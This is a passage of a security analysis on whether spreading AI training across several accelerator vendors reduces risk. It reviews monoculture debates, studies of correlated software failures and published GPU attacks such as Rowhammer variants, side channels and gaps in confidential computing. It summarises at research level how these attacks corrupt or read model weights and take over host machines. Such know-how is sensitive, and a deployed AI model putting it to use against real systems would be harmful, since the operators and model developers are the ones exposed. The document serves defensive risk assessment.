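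Attackers also choose their targets. In an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, Geer argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly of the desktop drew nearly all the attacks (Geer and Aucsmith, *Monoculture*, 2003). If he is right, the chance that someone finds and exploits a flaw in a platform should grow with its market share. Suppose the chance is 10% for a platform with the whole market and falls in proportion for smaller ones. Four equal platforms then have a 2.5% chance each. The expected share of the market exposed drops from 10% to 2.5%, and the chance that at least one platform is exposed is 9.6%, slightly less than with a monopoly, so splitting the market no longer adds to the risk of model theft.

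The risk therefore depends heavily on what attackers want. Criminals who want to break into as many machines as possible will study the most common system, but a spy who wants one company's weights will study whatever chips that company uses, however rare they are. The proportional rule thus understates the risk to a company that uses rare chips. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any system attracts attackers once it becomes popular. He noted that 16 of one year's 29 security advisories from CERT, an American computer emergency team, involved Linux or other open-source products. However, advisories count known flaws rather than break-ins, so they are weak evidence of which systems attackers prefer.

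Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that concentration influences threat, vulnerability and impact, the three parts of the usual risk equation. The simple model varies only impact.

Machines that share a platform are not all equally vulnerable to an attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later gave the example of the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. The others had different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs or updates. A dominant vendor can also send a fix to everyone at once, but customers have to install it. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier.

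Accelerators may be less varied than those PCs. An operator has good reasons to run the same driver on every machine in a cluster, since mixed versions make faults harder to trace. The assumption that all machines are exposed together may therefore be close to the truth within one training run, but it is probably too pessimistic across companies.

Securing several platforms also costs money. Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to make maintenance cheaper, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one of them. Continental Airlines faced the same choice about computers. After Slammer disrupted its operations, its head of information security considered diversifying and found that he would need specialised staff for each system, he told eWeek.

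If a company spreads a fixed security budget over four platforms, each could be less secure than a single platform would have been. Suppose *q* doubles to 0.2. The chance that all four are exposed is still only 0.16%, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 59%. A company that mainly fears theft would do much better to use one platform and have all its best engineers work on it.

The assumption of independence is the one on which the tiny probabilities depend most, and researchers have tested it with experiments and vulnerability records.

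### What the critics of diversity got right

Some critics accepted the theory but doubted it had any practical use. Bradner (2004) agreed that if an organisation used ten operating systems without common code, a flaw in one would affect only about a tenth of the organisation. But he thought it would be next to impossible to find more than three such systems. Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, told AP that more use of Linux would merely create a "duoculture", which would hardly deter sophisticated attackers. He said true diversity would require thousands of operating systems.

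Schneier came to a similar view. In 2006 he still thought that the danger had grown since the original paper, but he qualified his position in an exchange with Marcus Ranum, a security consultant who had attacked that paper from the start. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier wrote that the case against monoculture made sense "as far as it goes" but overlooked how much computers with the same software differ, as Storm had shown, and played down the drawbacks of diversity. He argued that one system configured by experts is safer than two configured by people who know each of them less well.

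Schneier's remaining objection was that potatoes come in hundreds of varieties and operating systems in two or three, and "two is little better than one." That isn't true for every harm. If each platform has a 10% chance of being exposed, adding a second independent one cuts the chance of total exposure from 10% to 1%. But a second platform increases the risk if an intruder needs only one way in, which was the case Schneier now had in mind. He wrote that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a mixture offers more weak points. In 2003 he and his co-authors had worried about everything failing at once. The two positions can both be correct because they concern different harms.

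Ranum's best-known objection was about threats that have nothing to do with sameness. A farmer who plants three strains of corn has some insurance against disease, he said, but without a fence the deer will eat all three. An employee with legitimate access to a model's weights is this sort of threat, because that employee can copy the weights whatever chips the model runs on.

The most useful criticism sorts attacks by whether diversity helps against them. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell, not Bruce Schneier.) Their analysis came from an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous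 Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three types of attack. The accelerator examples in the table are not from that report.

| Attack | What it exploits | Example with accelerators | Effect of using one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake by an administrator or user | An operator leaves a management network open to outsiders | Helps, because experts can prepare one careful setup |
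| Technology | A mistake by the developer | A flaw in a driver or in firmware | Hurts, because every copy has the flaw |
| Trust | Too much trust between machines | A cluster accepts commands from any server on its internal network | Helps somewhat, because there are fewer different ways in |

The workshop participants believed that configuration mistakes were the main source of vulnerability at the time, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture. They recommended adding defences against technology attacks, which they expected attackers to use once the easy configuration mistakes were fixed. They also recommended giving machines inside a network fewer privileges over each other, to defend against trust attacks.

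This advice rests on a belief about how common each type of attack is. The workshop participants had no data to check it, though they thought the National Security Agency probably did. They also warned that a state won't use a subtle attack while an obvious one works, so present attacks are a poor guide to future ones. AI developers expect states to try to steal their weights, so this warning is a reason for them not to rely too heavily on the configuration argument.

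### Randomizing copies of one product

Forrest and colleagues had suggested a way to get some diversity without a second vendor, which is called artificial diversity. A programming language leaves many details open, such as exactly where a program keeps its data in memory. Developers usually let these details come out the same in every copy. If they are randomized instead, every copy still does the same job but differs in ways that an attacker would need to know.

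They tried it by changing a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added random amounts of unused space to a program's working memory. The change stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, and it made a negligible difference to speed in tests on two other programs. One attack is weak evidence for a general method. Microsoft later built a version of it into Windows Vista, announcing the feature in 2006, and Geer called this "total vindication".

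The method has limits. It does not help when a program correctly follows an unsafe specification, and it can expose hidden bugs in legitimate software. Its protection is also only probabilistic, and Schneider stresses in the workshop report that it often works by turning a break-in into a crash. An AI developer would then lose hours of training instead of the model, which is usually preferable, but a crash does not help someone who needs the computation to finish.

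In the model, successful randomization splits one vendor's 65% into many smaller platforms, at least for flaws that depend on the randomized details. Every copy still has the flaw, but an attacker can no longer reuse the same work everywhere.

Making copies differ from one another is far easier in software than in silicon. A computer can rearrange a program each time it loads, with little overhead. A chip factory prints the same circuit pattern on every wafer, and a different pattern would need new masks and another round of testing. Nvidia does give each accelerator its own identity key, so someone who extracted the key from one chip could impersonate only that chip.

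Firmware falls in between. Its uniformity lets an attacker reuse a flaw, and also makes the chip easy to check. Nvidia could in principle build and sign a million versions, but anyone checking an attestation would then need a very long list of approved ones. Randomizing the firmware's layout after the chip has measured it would avoid this problem, though engineers would still find faults harder to reproduce.

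### Correlated losses and insurance

How the market is divided doesn't change the expected exposed share, but it may change the expected *loss*. In finance, spreading money over several investments usually reduces the risk without changing the expected return, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. But Chen, Kataria and Krishnan show in *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* that the expected loss is higher when all machines run the same software, so even a company that doesn't mind risk should want some variety.

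A hundred simultaneous failures cause more downtime than a hundred spread over the year, because failed machines have to wait longer for technicians when many fail at once. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan conclude that companies which consider only the convenience of compatible software will standardise too much. In their model, whether diversity is worthwhile depends on what it costs and on how much a company spends on prevention and repair staff.

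Suppose that, in the earlier example, damage grows with the square of the exposed share, so that exposing everything is 16 times as bad as exposing a quarter. With *q* = 0.1, the expected damage is 10% of the worst case with one platform and about 3% with four equal platforms, even though the average exposure is the same. For model theft, however, dividing the same average exposure among more platforms increases the expected loss, because the first theft does nearly all the damage and a second copy taken from another platform adds almost nothing.

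*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes the correlation of failures between machines inside one company from the correlation between companies. A malicious employee may damage many of an employer's systems but usually won't affect other companies, while a worm can spread both within a company and to others. Correlation inside a company influences whether it wants insurance, because all its systems could fail at once. Correlation between companies influences the premium, because the insurer may have to pay all its customers at the same time.

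Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 10% chance of a claim in a given year. It can expect an average of ten claims a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will receive more than 18 in fewer than one year in a hundred. But if they all depend on one driver flaw, there is a 10% chance each year that it will receive all 100. It then needs over five times as much money in reserve to cover the same average loss, and has to charge for holding it.

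Böhme and Kataria simulated such a market to find the combinations of correlation in which it could thrive. They also tried to measure correlation from attacks on decoy computers, since earlier evidence had been anecdotal. Their figures were rough, and they don't apply to accelerator firmware because they came from attacks on internet-connected decoys of that period. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), they point out that insurance can reward companies for better security through lower premiums and encourage them to share information about incidents. These benefits are lost if a market fails to form.

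By this reasoning, insurance should work well for a mistake that one operator makes in its own cluster, and badly for a flaw in a driver that most of the industry runs. AI insurers already face a similar problem with models. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and insurers protect themselves by excluding large outages at model providers and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure how far AI agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and data sources, which nobody tracks systematically. An insurer that also tracked accelerators, driver versions and controller firmware could charge more for a cluster that shares them with everyone else. Its customers would have a financial reason to care about a risk that mostly falls on other people.

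## Experiments and vulnerability studies: do different systems fail independently?

If four platforms each have a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that all four have one is 0.01%, but only if the flaws are independent. Engineers of safety-critical software once relied on the same calculation. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method dates from 1978, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical work. Airbus, for example, used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310.

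### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on 15 conditions. Many of these are geometrical, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

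Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

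Using two universities didn't prevent this. The shared faults turned up in programs from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program with this fault failed 231 tests, and another failed 37, all of which the first also failed. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

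### Objections and replies

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics blamed a casual programming process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of tests, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published figures. They also knew of no evidence that more testing would remove shared faults, since testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

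Another complaint was that the programs were small and the programmers were students. UCLA had also used students, and its program of about 1,300 lines was tiny by industry standards too. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student who had never worked professionally. The size of the programs does limit the result, though. They averaged 554 lines, and an accelerator's driver is vastly larger, so it has many more places where a programmer could make a mistake that nobody else makes.

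The critics also cited their own finding that, of the 82 faults the UCLA team removed from six programs before accepting them, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

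The two sides disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs in a group were wrong, but one critic wanted to count only cases in which they gave the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ, the mismatch at least shows that something is wrong.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, voting among groups of three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% in their own experiment, and from 0.6% to 0.02% in NASA's. They had claimed only that calculations based on independence exaggerate the benefits of diversity, not that diversity was useless.

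### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed how teams with no contact can produce correlated failures. They imagined a large population of programmers who might have been given the job, and defined the difficulty of an input, *θ*, as the fraction whose programs would fail on it.

If a company picks two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on a given input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

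chance that both fail = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared mean is what independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it disappears only if every input is equally difficult. (It measures differences between inputs, unlike the variance of the exposed share in the earlier model of market shares.)

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of all versions of a program to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A typical version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. In fact they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If the first version fails, the input must be among the 1%, so the second version's chance of failing is 10% instead of 0.1%.

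With these numbers, a majority vote among three programs fails on 0.028% of inputs. That failure rate is between three and four times lower than a single program's, but it would be more than 300 times lower if the programs failed independently. Voting can also do worse than a single program on hard inputs. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails on it about 65% of the time.

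The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a version for two parties that may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one party does well on the inputs the other finds hard. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A second accelerator vendor is therefore most useful if its engineers work differently from the first vendor's, which a different brand name doesn't guarantee.

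### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding tools, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then passed all of a million further tests.

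The rest did not fail independently. At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. When Ron and colleagues paired failing programs written in different languages, 81 of the 146 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Pairs from different coding tools often did too.

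Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the results as strong evidence for N-version programming. Across every possible group of three programs, failures per million tests averaged 131, compared with 387 for single programs. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. The experiment also used only one program from each combination of model, tool and language, so another run might give different counts.

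### Shared flaws in real products

Records of security flaws look much better for diversity. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) studied 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. Of the 55 possible pairs of systems, 11 had no flaw in common. That number rose to 21 when the researchers left out applications and counted only flaws that an attacker could use over a network.

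Operating systems with shared ancestry had far more flaws in common. Windows Server 2008 shared 282 of its 334 flaws with Windows Server 2003, while OpenBSD and Windows Server 2003 shared only two. The most widespread remotely exploitable flaw affected six systems. It was in their handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and let an attacker disrupt service but not steal data.

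Garcia and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study by Rajnovic. Of the 2,356 vulnerability notes that the American agency US-CERT published between 2000 and 2010, 21% described flaws affecting more than one vendor. The study covered all kinds of products, and a flaw in a shared component would count as affecting every vendor that included it.

Han, Gao and Deng (2009), in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, asked whether a company could protect itself by running two competing applications. Competing products seldom shared a flaw. Among the flaws published in 2007, the researchers found 410 that affected several applications, but only 29 of these affected products that could replace one another. They found attack code for all the affected products in 20 of the 29 cases, and in 14 of those the same code worked on every product.

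Running one application on several operating systems was less effective. In a sample of flaws in applications that supported more than one operating system, about 85% were present on several systems, although attackers would usually have had to adapt their code. The same may be true of flaws in a training framework that runs on different accelerators.

### Why the records look better than the experiments

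Knight and Leveson counted tests on which programs failed together, whatever the cause, while the database studies count flaws that two products share. Two operating systems with no shared flaw may still both be open to attack on the same day, through a different flaw in each. Knight and Leveson had already drawn this distinction between joint failures and shared flaws in their reply to the UCLA team.

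Two large programs have so many places for mistakes that independent programmers would almost never make the same one, so even a few shared flaws may be a sign of correlation, just as 1,255 coincidences in a million tests were. The students' programs also all had to solve the same geometrical problems, whereas operating systems differ in much of what they do.

The records are also incomplete. Garcia and colleagues warn that whoever reports a flaw may not have checked which other systems have it, and that less popular products get less scrutiny. Their count would miss a flaw that the database lists under a shared kernel, the core of an operating system. This may be why they found less overlap between versions of Linux than they expected, while Han and colleagues found that 64% of the Linux flaws in their data affected more than one version. Similarly, a search for two server brands might miss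 a flaw listed under the company that wrote the management-controller firmware for both.

### Flaws that crossed hardware vendors

In January 2018, researchers at Google and several universities disclosed two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. Either could let a program read data it should not have been able to see. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Meltdown affected mainly Intel's, along with some Arm and IBM designs, but not AMD's.

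The companies had all adopted speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed. They had not copied one another's circuits, but none had fully prevented that work from leaving traces. Operating system developers and chip makers responded with software and firmware updates, some of which slowed computers down, and later processors included hardware changes.

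By 2017, processors with speculative execution had been on sale for about two decades. A comparison of Intel's and AMD's published flaws that year would not have included Spectre, though both companies' products already had it. Two vendors' products can appear to share few flaws until someone discovers a new kind.

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination that could let one program read data the previous program had left in a small, fast memory. The researchers used it to recover a chatbot's answers to another user of the same GPU. Fixes varied by vendor and included firmware updates and, from AMD, an optional mode that clears the memory between programs.

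Nvidia's GPUs were not affected. A company that had moved shared work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's to diversify would have exposed itself to this flaw. One case can't establish that Nvidia's chips are safer in general, but it shows that a flaw can affect several vendors' chips but not the dominant vendor's.

### Applying the results to accelerators

None of these studies compares flaws across accelerator vendors. Garcia and colleagues classed only 1% of the flaws they studied as driver flaws, all in drivers for ordinary computers. Han and colleagues listed Nvidia's display driver among the products with no substitute, since replacing it requires changing the chip or finding an independent project that supports the chip. Published flaws would be a poor basis for comparison because outsiders can examine Nvidia's products more easily than Google's TPUs.

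Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies to accelerators too. Every vendor has to keep customers' data apart, clear memory between jobs and reject unauthorised firmware, and where one of these tasks is hard, several vendors may get it wrong. But the tenfold excess of coincident failures measured in 1986 doesn't carry over, because it came from running short programs on random inputs, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

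Correlation can nevertheless substantially change the earlier results for four platforms. Suppose that in one year out of five, someone discovers a new kind of flaw that gives each platform a separate 50% chance of exposure, and that in other years there is no risk. Each platform still has a 10% chance of exposure on average, but the chance that all four are exposed rises to 1.25%, 125 times the figure for independent flaws. The chance that at least one is exposed falls from 34% to about 19%. Correlation therefore weakens the case for diversity as protection against a total shutdown, but it also reduces the extra theft risk of using several platforms.

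Testing is unlikely to settle how strongly the failures of different systems are correlated. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. The handful of accelerator vendors also provides far fewer cases to count than an experiment with 27 programs.

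The correlation may also be growing. Ghanem argues that organisations with separate staff and finances can have the same blind spots if they use the same AI model to write or check their code. He presents part of this argument as an untested hypothesis, but Ron and colleagues' agents repeated one another's mistakes even when the models came from different companies. If engineers at Nvidia and AMD rely on similar models to write and review their drivers, the two drivers could come to have more flaws in common, even without sharing any code.

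## Laboratory attacks on accelerators: what they reached

The most direct evidence about flaws in accelerators comes from laboratory attacks on the chips. Like the published lists of flaws, the results can't show whether Nvidia's chips are weaker than Google's or Amazon's, because researchers have mostly tested Nvidia's.

A successful attack on one card proves that a flaw exists. Monoculture determines how many sites share the flaw, while isolation and access determine how many of those sites an attacker can reach, so even a serious and widespread flaw can be out of an outsider's reach.

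### Memory faults on workstation cards

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to one row of cells can change bits in nearby rows. Researchers discovered it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of it on a separate graphics card, the RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The card uses GDDR6 memory, which is common in gaming and workstation cards, whereas the accelerators in frontier training clusters use high-bandwidth memory. The attacker needs no administrator rights but has to share the card with the victim and run a program on it.

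The team found only eight bits that flipped in the four sections of memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. When they changed a single bit in the weights of each of five well-known image-recognition models, average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1%, taking the worst of 50 tries per model. A drop that large is easy to notice. Two of the four bits they tried had almost no effect, and none of the eight could do the same damage to models that store each weight in 32 bits instead of 16.

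The team reported the attack to Nvidia in January 2025. In July, Nvidia advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes Nvidia's notice, which cited the researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, and many systems run without it.

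AMD also responded, although nobody had attacked its cards. Its *GPUHammer* lists AMD products with GDDR6 memory and says that AMD supports ECC for that memory. The weakness is in the memory, which rival vendors also use, and not in Nvidia's processor. But AMD's list only identifies cards with the same type of memory, and some of them may not have the flaw.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) went much further on the same model of card, again with ECC off. Their unprivileged program gained access to all of the card's memory. They read secret keys that Nvidia's cryptography library was using, and the weights of a language model. They also altered the code of a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. They then took full administrative control of the host computer, despite an IOMMU, a hardware barrier that restricts which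 parts of the host's memory a device can access. Giving each customer a separate card doesn't prevent this attack if the customer runs untrusted code.

The takeover of the host depended on flaws in Nvidia's driver, which accepted data from the accelerator without checking it properly. These flaws matter more for monoculture than the memory fault does, because only certain cards have shown the fault, while Lin and colleagues confirmed the driver flaws in a range of driver versions. They also confirmed the flaws on a laptop GPU and an L4 server GPU. Neither had shown the memory fault in their tests, so they simulated it. They suggested that the driver treat everything it receives from the accelerator as untrusted. When they reported the attack in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 reward.

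In 2026, two other teams published similar attacks on the A6000, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both took over the host only when the IOMMU was off. ECC still stopped all of these attacks.

### The attack that overcame error correction

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that ECC was not enough. They tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block, where ECC can't repair them.

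Lin and colleagues could test ECC itself only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud company that gave them no way to turn it on. About once an hour, the A6000 detected an error it couldn't repair, and every program on the card stopped until someone reset the card. The Hacker News reported one such error every two hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated crashes would put a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

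They also took control of the host when ECC was on, after about four days of preparation on the card. Of the 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, 26 could be used for this, but only if the host's IOMMU was off. One other error, which ECC didn't detect, gave them control even with the IOMMU on.

The team told Nvidia in April 2026 and kept the work secret until late August at Nvidia's request. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientific research, summarised Nvidia's new guidance for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence, and a new driver alone won't solve the problem. Nvidia also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors, review who shares their GPUs, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance.

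Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. The IOMMU defeated 26 of the 27 usable errors, so "substantially limit" fits the results, but "block" is too strong.

When OSG sent its warning, the attack had no CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability databases use. A study that counted published flaws, as the studies of operating systems did, would therefore have missed it.

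### Chips with high-bandwidth memory

None of these studies produced a memory fault on an accelerator with high-bandwidth memory. GPUHammer tested the A100 and GPUThor tested the A30, both of which use this memory. Neither paper reports a test on the H100 or any later data-centre accelerator with high-bandwidth memory, the chips that matter most for frontier training.

| Memory type | Nvidia products | Result in these studies |
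|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Bits flipped |
| GDDR6 or GDDR6X | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop, RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips |
| HBM2e | A100 | No flips |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, H200, Blackwell accelerators | No test reported |

The teams don't know why the attacks failed on the A100 and A30. Their memory might tolerate more disturbance or have a better built-in defence. On the A100, error correction inside the memory chips could also hide single bit flips from the tester. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on specialised test equipment, so high-bandwidth memory isn't immune as a class. Error correction inside the chip has also failed to stop Rowhammer in DDR5, the memory used in recent ordinary computers. Nvidia includes Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

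Data-centre accelerators since the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, so a crash is less likely to stop other users' work. This doesn't help with errors the accelerator fails to detect.

The failed attacks on two older accelerators and the successful attacks on workstation cards are both weak evidence about whether an H100 is safe. Even the same type of memory can behave differently from one product to another. OSG warned its members about their A10s because these have GDDR6 memory like the vulnerable cards, but the GPUThor team found no bit flips on an A10.

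The experiments also didn't test whether an attacker could corrupt a long training run without anyone noticing. The 2025 and 2026 demonstrations on AI models damaged or copied only finished models.

### Side channels between users

Programs that share a GPU compete for its memory and caches, so small delays in one can sometimes reveal information about another. *Leaky DNN* (Wei et al., 2020) showed that a program taking turns with a neural network on one GPU could recover much of the network's structure, such as the types and order of its layers.

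Separate GPUs can also leak information if a fast link connects them. In *Spy in the GPU Box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues attacked a DGX-1, an Nvidia server with eight linked GPUs. From one GPU, they could identify which application was running on another and work out the size of a layer in a small neural network. *NVBleed* (2025) describes further leaks through the links themselves. Unlike the memory-fault results, these include data-centre hardware with high-bandwidth memory, though the DGX-1 is several generations old.

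Lin and colleagues write in the GPUBreach paper that *Leaky DNN* and *Spy in the GPU Box* leaked models' "parameters". Here "parameters" means design choices, such as the number of units in a layer, not the weights. Knowing a frontier model's design might help a competitor, but it would still have to train its own model. The LeftoverLocals leak was more serious because it exposed another user's data directly.

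In 2019, Nvidia restricted its performance counters to administrators by default, after researchers had used them to spy on other programs. That removed a convenient source of information, but a program can still gather some by timing its own work. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one data-centre accelerator more strictly, but Gu and colleagues cite research that found gaps in the isolation between customers sharing it.

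Exclusive use of a cluster removes much of this exposure. Gu and colleagues point out that attacks on the GPU itself typically require the attacker and the victim to share an environment with direct access to it. If a developer rents or owns a whole cluster and runs only its own programs there, an outsider has no place from which to measure the delays. Chatbot users have no such place either, because they send text rather than GPU programs.

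Some exposure remains, because researchers have picked up information from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions using equipment near the machine, without running their own code on it. Malicious code that a developer installs by mistake would also run inside the cluster, although it might have easier ways to steal a model than timing other programs.

### What confidential computing protects

A developer that rents a cluster also has to worry about the company that runs it, and Nvidia designed its confidential computing mode to counter that threat. In this mode, the host processor and the accelerator encrypt the data they exchange, and the accelerator blocks the host from reading its protected memory.

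Outsiders have found these promises hard to check. Wang and Oswald warned in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) that weaknesses in earlier designs might carry over to the H100. But they had to rely on Nvidia's white paper, because Nvidia was still developing the software.

A year later, Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, experimented on a real H100. They assumed that an attacker controlled the host, and examined six routes that data takes between the processor and the accelerator. On the routes they could observe, encryption protected the sensitive contents but not all the information around them. The host could see when the driver sent certain commands, and might be able to repeat or reorder them. The duration of a large transfer gave some indication of its size. When the accelerator finished erasing memory, it sent an unprotected signal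 that the host could alter. The leaked information was about the computation, not model weights or users' data.

The team also checked how many of the accelerator's control registers, which hold its settings and status, the host could read. About 8% of the locations they tried returned a value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still leaves 1,042 readable locations whose purpose Nvidia hasn't fully documented.

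The remaining route, CUDA's, carries the model weights and training data. CUDA's runtime and the part of the driver that serves it are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how Nvidia ought to protect this data. They couldn't inspect the firmware inside the chip either, so the independent evidence is thinnest for the route that carries the most valuable data. They reported their findings to Nvidia. Newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory, but the signals that follow are still unprotected.

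The test also used only one of the server's eight accelerators, because confidential mode couldn't yet combine them. Frontier training requires thousands to work together. Nvidia later added a mode for using several H100s together. It encrypts their traffic with the processor but not with one another. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. The paper reports that the Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the links between accelerators, but that no cloud company was yet offering Blackwell chips in confidential mode. Later benchmarks have measured how fast that mode runs on Blackwell, but not whether its encryption has gaps.

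Confidential mode may also help against the attacks on shared cards, because it gives each accelerator to a single virtual machine. The GPUHammer team expected this to stop one customer from using their attack to corrupt another's data. The GPUBreach team listed the effect of confidential mode on its own attack as unknown.

Researchers with physical access to servers have also undermined attestation on the Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's confidential mode relies on.

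### From one card to many sites

The earlier model of market shares assumed that a flaw exposes every machine on its platform. A more realistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

reachable share = platform's share of computing × fraction of it with the flaw × fraction of that where the attacker can run a program

Nvidia's share of computing power is roughly 65%. If 60% of that share had a flawed driver and an attacker could run programs on 5% of the affected part, the attacker could reach just under 2% of the total. The 65% is estimated from data, but the other two figures are invented for this example and could vary widely from flaw to flaw.

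Buying from more vendors lowers the first number, updating drivers lowers the second, and isolating clusters lowers the third. An operator can do most of the updating and isolating without waiting for the market to change. A company with a closed cluster may gain more from keeping it closed than from replacing half its accelerators with another brand.

The workstation cards in the GPUThor study have a proven flaw, and cloud companies rent them out, sometimes with ECC off. Published tests have shown no memory fault in the H100, and an outsider can't simply rent time on one in a closed training cluster. Rowhammer is therefore a much greater risk for the rented cards.

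Isolation can also fail suddenly. One stolen administrator password might let an intruder run programs throughout a cluster, and if all the cluster's machines use the same driver, a flaw in that driver exposes all of them at once. Good isolation makes such a break-in less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

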